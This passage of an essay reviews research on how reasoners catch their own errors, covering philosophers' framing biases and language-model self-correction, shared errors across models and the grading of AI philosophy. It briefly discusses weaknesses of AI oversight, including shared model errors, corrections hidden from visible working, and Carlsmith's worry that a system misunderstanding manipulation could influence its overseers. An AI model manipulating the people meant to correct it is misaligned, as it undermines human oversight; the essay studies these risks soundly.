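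If that is right, added intelligence can entrench an error, much as a perceptive believer gets better at avoiding the questions that lead to doubt. But the finding may not hold up. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for it in a large probability sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Their result makes the claim that numeracy worsens partisan reasoning too uncertain to rely on, though it also gives little support to the hope that numeracy reduces it.

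The original experiment also somewhat supports the many-heuristics hypothesis, at least when we apply it to a society. Numerate liberals had a motive to read correctly the tables that numerate conservatives were inclined to misread. A group with both in it would probably have included somebody who could point out the mistake.

### Philosophers and the runaway trolley

Philosophers are the obvious group to study for finding out what an ability to philosophise can do. They have spent years questioning assumptions for a living, and some of their favourite examples are good tests of consistency.

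In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. Many people think it is acceptable to turn the switch but not to push the man. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that people's judgements of pairs like this depend on which case they read first, although the order presumably has no bearing on whether either act is right. The effect was about as large for professional philosophers as for other people.

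Critics replied that experts on these cases, or philosophers who had stopped to think, would do better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides, and how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

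When people read the switch case first, 24 per cent gave it and the pushing case the same moral rating, compared with 45 per cent when they read the pushing case first. The study didn't find that philosophers were less affected by the order than others beyond what chance could explain, and it was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small advantage. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated both trolley cases equally in one order and 56 per cent in the other (in some versions a trapdoor replaced the push). This swing was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

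The framing effect was larger still. In problems like the one about the disease, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned people being saved, and 79 per cent when they mentioned people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and 13 per cent claimed expertise on them. Neither group of philosophers was noticeably more consistent than the rest.

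When people were told to reflect, the typical time they spent on the first trolley case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds. Reflection also changed their views. Of those told to reflect, 39 per cent gave the two trolley cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But the order of the cases, which should be irrelevant, influenced their answers just as much as it influenced the others'.

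One could deny that these are errors. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the certain programme under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second problem each person saw, which had the same kind of wording, and it wasn't. Answers to the second problem moved towards the usual answers under the opposite wording, probably because people were trying to be consistent with their first answer, which the first problem's wording had influenced.

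There is some evidence that philosophers, more than other people, let such influences on their judgements about cases affect the general principles they accept. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect if they had read the cases in one order, and 46 per cent if they had read them in the other. The method of reflective equilibrium recommends fitting principles to judgements, so if the judgements depend on something irrelevant, the principles will too. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for this effect on the principle again in 2015, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the earlier result may have been due to chance, or the effect may depend on details of the design.

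These results are fairly strong evidence against the view that people who can philosophise will quickly notice distortions in their own judgement. They are much weaker evidence against the single-ability hypothesis, because a minute and a half is not long for philosophical reflection. In ordinary life, a philosopher who cared about her answer could read the cases in both orders, talk to colleagues and come back to them next week. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising and were still inclined to think that the effect disappears at some level of expertise, though they hadn't found that level.

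### Different people, different mistakes

Other studies also failed to find that expertise protects philosophers from bias. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) reported in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that even experts' views on free will varied with personality. Extraversion helped predict whether they thought people could have free will in a deterministic universe, although it should have no bearing on the answer.

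Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral Intuitions*, compared how people judge an act when they imagine doing it themselves and when they imagine someone else doing it. The judgements of philosophers and non-philosophers shifted by about the same amount between the two cases, but in opposite directions. Tobia and other colleagues reported the same pattern when they filled a room with a clean smell, although effects of smells on moral judgement have often failed to replicate.

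If philosophers judge themselves too harshly and other people judge themselves too leniently, their disagreement could lead someone to ask why. Training in philosophy may therefore be more useful for producing different errors than for removing them. That would favour the many-heuristics hypothesis, but a couple of small studies are weak evidence for it.

### Training that helps

Philosophers do better than other people on some reasoning tests. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers were better than other people at puzzles like this. They also cite work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating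 arguments and evidence than other groups, including schoolteachers. However, people who enjoy finding their own mistakes may be more likely to study philosophy in the first place.

People who doubt their answer to the bat-and-ball problem can also add up the prices to see whether it is wrong, a kind of check that the trolley cases don't provide.

Teaching people about one particular error can also work. In the Linda problem, participants read about a woman who sounds like a feminist activist, and most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Truong (2022), in a master's thesis at York University in Canada, replicated a finding that people can learn to avoid this error and apply the lesson to new problems, even when the experimenter disguises the purpose of the training. General training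 has worked less consistently. In a 1986 study, students did no better on a standard logic puzzle after a 40-hour course in formal logic.

So a specific lesson helps more reliably than a general one, as the many-heuristics hypothesis predicts. Each lesson adds a rule that catches a particular kind of error. A defender of the single-ability hypothesis can answer that somebody had to think of the lesson first, and that Tversky and Kahneman had no rule to lead them to the Linda problem. The training studies don't test this reply, because the teachers already knew about the error.

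### Is there a general factor of rationality?

If people avoided errors mainly by using one ability, those good at avoiding one error should be good at avoiding others. Psychologists look for this pattern with factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in scores on several tests could come from a single underlying quantity. Burgoyne and colleagues gave 331 participants four tests of rationality and ten tests of intelligence, memory and attention.

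| Test | Average result | Correlation with the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like Linda | 2.3 right out of 7 | 0.86 |
| Choosing between a base rate and a stereotype | 37% right | 0.57 |
| Choosing which cards could disprove a rule | 0.7 right out of 10 | 0.33 |
| Estimating a probability from a base rate and a test result | wrong by 41 percentage points | left out |

Someone guessing would have got 3.5 of the Linda problems right on average, so the average participant did worse than chance. Burgoyne and colleagues found a common factor in three of the tests, which they called rationality. It had a correlation of 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two share about 29 per cent of their variation. The three tests still had something in common after the researchers controlled for intelligence.

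On the fourth test, participants who did better on everything else tended to be further from the right answers. It used problems like the following. Suppose 1 per cent of people have skin cancer, and a test for it is right 99.5 per cent of the time whether or not the patient is ill. If the test is positive, the probability of cancer is about 67 per cent, because there are so many healthy people for it to be wrong about. Possibly the participants who did better elsewhere answered 99.5 per cent, while people who didn't follow the question said something like 50 and were closer by accident. Stanovich and West had seen the same reversal in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledged that one could take it as evidence against a single ability behind all four tests, and left the fourth test out of the analysis because a factor that included it would have been hard to interpret.

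Researchers disagree about what such a factor means. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak have long argued that intelligence tests miss something important about rational thinking, and in 2016 they published a much longer assessment with 20 parts. Its total score correlated at 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies, which makes rationality and intelligence look less separate than in the Atlanta study. Other researchers have often needed more than one factor to describe the results of rationality tests. Burgoyne and colleagues say that their factor mostly reflects reasoning about probability, and that scores on their tests may correlate partly because the tests use similar kinds of question. They also cite a 2016 study in which intelligence, together with two habits concerning how much evidence people want before they commit themselves, explained all of the overlap between reasoning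 tests.

One candidate for what people need besides intelligence to reason well is the disposition to stop and think when an answer comes easily, which is different from the capacity to work the answer out. This disposition sounds a bit like an ability to philosophise. But in a 2008 study, a measure of such dispositions explained only 3 per cent of the variation in rationality that remained after accounting for students' entrance test scores.

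Even a strong general factor would not be good evidence for a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a mind made of many small independent processes could produce such a factor. Suppose each test draws on a random half of a very large number of these processes. Any two tests will then have about half their processes in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no process is more general than any other.

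A weak factor would not be good evidence against a single ability either, because factor analysis deals only with differences between people. If everyone had the same ability to philosophise, it would contribute nothing to a correlation, just as having a heart doesn't help to explain why some people run faster than others. For the same reason, factor analysis can't detect an error that everybody makes. These studies therefore help explain why some people reason better than others, but they provide very little evidence about which hypothesis is true.

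### Why groups do better

Most people get the selection task in the table above wrong. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards could show that the rule is false, and most pick the A and the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7, because the 7 breaks the rule if there is an A on the back, while the 4 can't break it whatever is on its other side.

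David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 students in 1998. Only 9 per cent of the 32 students who worked alone got it right, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six who could discuss it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use this and similar results to support their theory that people evolved to reason so that they could persuade others and judge others' arguments. On their view, people are lazy and one-sided when producing arguments but much more demanding when listening to them, so they reason well in a dispute but badly alone. Their theory is a more developed version of a suggestion from the 2010 thread.

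A group might succeed because one member sees the answer and convinces the others, rather than because of the variety of people in it. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, about 40 per cent of such groups will include at least one of them. The groups did better than that, which suggests that discussion helped some of them find an answer that no member would have found alone. The evidence is rather thin, though, because only 32 people worked alone. The true rate could be as high as 20 per cent, and then about 71 per cent of groups would include someone who could solve the puzzle.

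A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues separates the effect of variety from the effect of checking. Participants solved some reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they evaluated what they thought were other people's answers, but one of the arguments was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice this rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. Those who rejected a bad argument had the same brain, upbringing and heuristics as a few minutes earlier, but found the mistake because they were now looking for one.

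Much of the benefit of working in a group on puzzles like these may therefore come from extra checking, which a sufficiently self-critical person could do alone. That would support the single-ability hypothesis, because people would already have the ability to detect errors and only fail to use it on themselves. But these puzzles have a definite answer that people recognise when someone explains it. When a question has no such answer, the make-up of the group seems to matter more. In a 2005 experiment in Colorado, small groups of like-minded people, either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The groups had plenty of people to check each argument, but nobody who wanted to find fault with it. After the discussions, both sides held more extreme views and disagreed less among themselves.

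A better test would give the same problem to groups of the same size and ability, some made up of similar people and some of people with different training. If the mixed groups corrected more errors, the cause would be their variety of methods. Hong and Page's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that somebody in the pool can always improve on the current answer.

### Was there ever enough intelligence?

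Every result so far is compatible with the single-ability hypothesis, which is about what would happen with enough intelligence. Perhaps no participant had enough. If we tested a hundred chimpanzees on algebra, the cleverest would do no better than the rest, but that wouldn't show that intelligence doesn't help with algebra. Similarly, the whole range of human intelligence could lie below the level needed to reliably notice how framing affects one's own judgement, in which case we would expect the flat relationship that Stanovich and West found.

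The defence is weaker than it looks, because people did discover framing effects. First-year students could understand them once Tversky and Kahneman had explained them. Human intelligence was evidently enough to make the correction, so the difficulty must lie in noticing that one is needed. Tversky and Kahneman discovered the effects by giving different versions of a problem to different people and comparing the results, not by reflection alone. This favours the less gloomy alternative to both hypotheses, that people mostly correct their errors by observing the consequences.

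The defender could say that devising the experiment was itself philosophy. That is reasonable, but using philosophical ability this way requires other people to experiment on. The defender would also be conceding that a philosopher working alone might never have discovered the result.

The defence cannot be tested until its defenders say how much intelligence would be enough, because otherwise they could always ask for more. Suppose they agreed on a level well above that of the participants so far, and on a set of errors that people readily understand once someone explains them. Experimenters would then need reasoners at a range of levels up to that one, all able to philosophise by some agreed standard, and would count how many noticed each error without a hint. If the share who understood the explanation rose to nearly 100 per cent while the share who noticed the error unaided stayed at,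 say, 5 per cent, it would be hard to maintain that the rest missed it for lack of intelligence. An error that became more common at higher levels, as the one in the skin cancer problem seems to within the human range, would be stronger evidence against the defence. If the share who noticed began to rise steeply at some level, the defenders would have been right about the chimpanzees.

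## What language models show

Such a test is easier to run on machines than on people. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can count a model's errors on a thousand problems, change one thing about its training or instructions, and count again. Dai asked his question in 2010 with building AI in mind, so these models are also the kind of reasoner he wanted to know about.

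### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came close to separating the ability to understand a correction from the ability to notice that one is needed. Each problem had two versions containing the same mistake. In one, the mistake was in the user's message. In the other, it was at the start of the model's answer, as though the model had written it, and the model had to continue from there.

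Llama-3.1-8B, a small model made by Meta, solved 65.2 per cent of a set of school maths problems when the mistake was the user's, but only 1.9 per cent when it was the model's own. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

For this model it is 1 − 1.9/65.2, or about 97 per cent. The average for 14 models was 64.5 per cent. (This measure leaves out any mistake that a model can't correct in either place, so it covers only some of a model's blind spots.)

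Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own answer. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Where the mistake was | Very easy questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's own answer, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

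The word "Wait" gives no information about what the mistake is, so the models must already have had most of the knowledge they needed to correct it. In this way they resemble the people who rejected their own bad arguments when they thought someone else had written them.

Larger models did not reliably avoid the problem. Tsui found it in models of very different sizes, including Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model of 2025, which had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Training made much more difference. Most of the example answers that developers use to train ordinary chat models contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. When Tsui trained Llama further on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. More than 98 per cent of those examples were not about maths, although two of the three tests were.

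This is some evidence for the single-ability hypothesis, because a habit the model learned on one subject exposed mistakes in another. But the habit was rechecking answers by a familiar method, and none of the problems required the model to question a concept.

The habit may not have a single source, either. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of activity that depends on whether the user or the model wrote the text. Directly changing this pattern raised Llama's accuracy after its own mistakes in school maths from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. Adding "Wait" hardly affected the pattern, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes as an open question why a model is less able to recognise an error it wrote itself.

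All these mistakes were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, perhaps because they didn't know enough to correct the rest. So checking again doesn't seem to be enough for models to correct most of the mistakes they actually leave in their work.

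### Models that learn to check their work

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before its final answer. Its developers usually train it, or a model it learns from, by rewarding correct answers. Tsui tested such models on planted mistakes and found that they had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better after their own mistakes than after the user's. Prompting an ordinary model with one word worked nearly as well. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 56.7 per cent after its own mistakes and 90.2 per cent with "Wait" added, while the reasoning model built from it averaged 90.8 per cent.

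Later work on reasoning models' own mistakes is less encouraging. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to problems from five maths datasets. More than 90 per cent of the time, further reflection confirmed the first answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, under 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

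That figure is less bad than it sounds, because right answers don't need correcting. Suppose a model gets 80 problems out of 100 right at first and 83 right in the end. It has corrected a net 3 of its 20 mistakes, or 15 per cent. The models in the study gained between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points from reflecting, which made up between a sixth and a half of everything they wrote. They reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

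Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on examples with different amounts of reflection. The models trained on the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least, but nearly all of the gain came from more correct first answers. Perhaps examples with several routes to each answer had taught them more ways to solve a problem.

Language models sometimes correct errors without writing the correction down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models from the DeepSeek-R1 family that were given working that contained a planted error. They reached the right answer with the error still in the working in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. Counting visible corrections can therefore greatly understate a model's ability to correct itself, and a person reading the working can't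 tell which errors affected the answer.

A more accurate model may correct a smaller share of its own mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models got 94 per cent of the questions right but corrected only 16.7 per cent of its mistakes, while the two weaker models corrected 26.8 and 29.1 per cent. This may be because a better model makes its mistakes on harder questions. A fair comparison would give every model the same mistakes to correct, as Tsui did.

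The same experiment gives some support to Dai's suggestion that philosophical competence could be a list of separate scores. Of the two weaker models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 per cent of its errors and a version of Claude detected only 10.1 per cent, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors. In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), which used exam questions with pictures, GPT-5 was the worst model at detecting errors and the best at correcting them. Detecting errors and correcting them seem to be partly separate skills, at least in these models.

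### When the critic is wrong

Checking can also make answers worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five ordinary models reviewed their own answers to questions about materials science. They improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. Checking an answer in this subject often takes nearly as much knowledge as finding it. The models did the most damage on easy questions, where most of their first answers were right.

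In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that even if a self-correcting system's critic is usually right, it doesn't follow that the system should always obey it. Suppose an AI agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 900 are sound. Its critic, the part that judges its reasoning, is right 90 per cent of the time, so it objects to 90 of the 100 unsound conclusions and 90 of the sound ones. Another part, which can use information that the critic can't, decides which conclusions to keep. Of those the critic objected to, it drops 70 unsound conclusions and 10 sound ones. If the critic had a veto, the agent would drop another 20 unsound conclusions, but also another 80 sound ones.

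The critic's overall record is a poor guide here because a veto matters only when the critic and the agent disagree. Agolli thinks an objection should lead to further checks without settling the matter. He also warns against training the two to agree, since the critic could learn to approve whatever the agent believes. Experiments would have to show whether real AI agents have useful information that their critics lack. But his argument applies to any arbiter, including a person's. To know which side to believe, an arbiter needs to know how often each is right when they disagree.

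### Do different models make different mistakes?

A model may be able to find errors that another model misses in its own work, but this is less likely if both tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. One of their data sets has the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time, but the real models agreed about 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

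Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that 70 per cent of those who get a question wrong choose the same option, and 15 per cent choose each of the other two wrong options. When two people who have never met both get the question wrong, they would choose the same answer about 54 per cent of the time. So the 60 per cent figure doesn't by itself show that the models' errors have a common origin. Models from the same company, or built on the same design, agreed more than others did, which is stronger evidence. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared company and design.

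Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions, so they had to allow for the fact that two good models will agree often just because both are right. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of the questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3), so their expected agreement is 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 87 per cent, they score about 0.30. Two models that are right only 60 per cent of the time have an expected agreement of 41.3 per cent, and would get the same score by agreeing on 59 per cent. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to each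 option, so it can also distinguish a confident answer from a near guess.)

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes had in common. The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain much of this trend, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests that difficulty would explain it, since good models would make mistakes only on questions that are hard for everyone.

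Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the errors that models share. If the key is wrong on 2 questions of a 100-question test, two excellent models may both answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. If each model also makes three real errors, two of its five recorded errors will be shared errors that came from the key.

Even if stronger models do share a larger proportion of their errors, this doesn't show that there is a floor below which the number of shared errors can't fall. Suppose two weak models each make 40 errors and share 20 of them, while two strong models each make 10 and share 8. The proportion shared rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the number of shared errors falls from 20 to 8.

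The most likely common cause is training. Developers train their models on much of the same text, often by similar methods, and Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Ten language models are therefore like ten students who learned from the same textbook, and asking all ten will catch fewer errors than asking ten independent witnesses would. This suggests that independence among models is hard to get. It is only weak evidence against the many-heuristics hypothesis, which requires rules with different origins, because neither study varied the origins of the models' methods while keeping their ability the same.

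Models may also share weaknesses with the people whose writing they learn from. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested six models that can read images on reasoning with planted errors. All six had the most trouble detecting omissions, and so did human readers. The models may have picked up this weakness from human writing, or omissions may be hard for anyone to notice. An omission puts nothing on the page that could contradict what the reader knows, just as Dai's Bayesian machine can't update a hypothesis it lacks.

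### Is there a scale of intelligence?

"Given enough raw intelligence" suggests a scale on which some point counts as enough. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is such a scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighing them against one another would be arbitrary.

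Under a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which of two machines is more intelligent can depend on how much weight each environment gets. The formula multiplies an agent's score in every environment by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two environments. One machine scores 0.9 on puzzles and 0.3 on finding its way around, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second machine is more intelligent, by 0.65 to 0.60. If puzzles get 70 per cent of the weight, the first is ahead by 0.72 to 0.59.

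Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier may classify thousands of photographs correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think one such mistake shows that the system is unintelligent, any more than optical illusions show that people are. They expect every intelligent system to have blind spots, which depend on how it works and where it came from.

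If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there may be no single quantity for the level *L* to measure, which is a problem for the one-level reading of the single-ability hypothesis. The case-by-case reading is less affected, because each blind spot could require its own mixture of abilities. A defender of the hypothesis could measure raw intelligence by computing power, which does have a scale, but two machines with equal computing power can detect very different things. A system could still be better than people at everything even if any overall ranking of intelligence is arbitrary, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such a system is less likely than an uneven one.

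*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes this as a dispute between realists, who think intelligence is one universal capacity, and pluralists, who think it is many. One of its examples is a desert ant that finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has gone, a method that works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem in different ways. A pluralist replies that there is no shared problem until an observer describes one. But if pluralists count every method that suits its surroundings as intelligent, the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything.

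Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists read the same evidence differently. When larger models do better on many tasks, realists see progress towards a universal method, while pluralists see improvement on particular tests. When a model fails, realists tend to think it needs more data or computing power, while pluralists tend to think it is the wrong kind of system for the task. The similarity of models' mistakes could also be read both ways. It may arise because all good reasoners converge on one way of thinking and its remaining faults, or because the developers used the same data. To find out, someone would have to train equally able models on very different material.

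### Philosophical competence by default

All the results so far come from questions with an answer key. The evidence here on philosophy itself is much thinner. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts current models somewhere below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. This is one reader's impression of how well the models argue, not how often they are right.

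The blogger's argument for optimism is that people have discovered philosophical truths even though their ability to do so was only a side effect of evolution. AI developers can aim at philosophical competence much more directly, so they should be able to do better. The blogger thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but is unsure whether a superintelligent machine would be good at philosophy by default.

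The argument faces the selection problem, because a list of philosophical truths that people have discovered can't include the errors they all still share. The blogger also worries that a machine with the wrong starting points, like Anna or Ben, might only become more consistent by reasoning. One reply in the post is that models will pick up human intuitions from human writing. That would help where the intuitions are sound, but it would also pass on any mistake that nearly everyone makes.

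One plan in the post is for human philosophers to grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, then for the best systems to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. People often can, as when they admire a proof they could not have found. But when Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, each marker tended to underrate models more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong itself. The comparison isn't exact, since those markers compared answers and the philosophers would judge arguments. Still, a grader who wrongly rejects a premise may well think an argument from it is bad.

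Another plan, suggested by the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. Developers would see which systems did best in areas where people can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems about philosophy.

Two systems can have equally good records on questions with known answers and still disagree about moral ones. Suppose one trusts judgements about particular cases and the other trusts general principles. They could forecast elections and prove theorems equally well, because neither task depends much on that difference, but give opposite answers when asked whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Their records give no reason to believe one over the other. For the same reason, a model's steady improvement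 on questions with known answers doesn't show that it is improving on questions without an agreed answer.

The post suggests trusting the answers that different systems agree on. Their agreement would be good evidence if the systems really had different origins, but the studies of shared errors give reason to check first whether they do.

### Philosophy in a human way

In the ninth essay of his series on the alignment problem, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend, Joe Carlsmith describes philosophy as a way of extending concepts to cases they did not originally cover. People learn what "honest" or "manipulative" means from everyday examples, and then have to decide what the words mean for a machine that understands its users far better than they understand themselves. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, doesn't assume that philosophical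 questions have one right answer that every good reasoner would find.

There may be several consistent ways to extend such a concept, and people may care which one a machine uses even if none is objectively correct. Carlsmith therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", extending concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He doesn't think this has to be perfect, or that people must solve philosophy before they build advanced AI. Many philosophical mistakes do little harm, and a system that is unsure can often ask. He worries more about mistakes over what counts as manipulation, because a system that misunderstood this could influence the people who were supposed to correct it.

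Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of philosophising in this way by default, but thinks the disposition to do so will be harder to produce. Tsui's models are a simple example of the difference, since they could correct mistakes but usually didn't correct their own. A few thousand examples largely fixed that, but somebody had to know which corrections were right. Carlsmith points out that no experiment supplies this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. Researchers can record what philosophers come to agree on, but the philosophers could all be wrong.

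His goal is also in tension with the hope of using machines to find errors that all people share, because a machine that extends concepts exactly as people do is likely to make the same mistakes. One that extends them differently might notice a mistake that no human has questioned, but people would then have to decide whether the error was in their thinking or the machine's.
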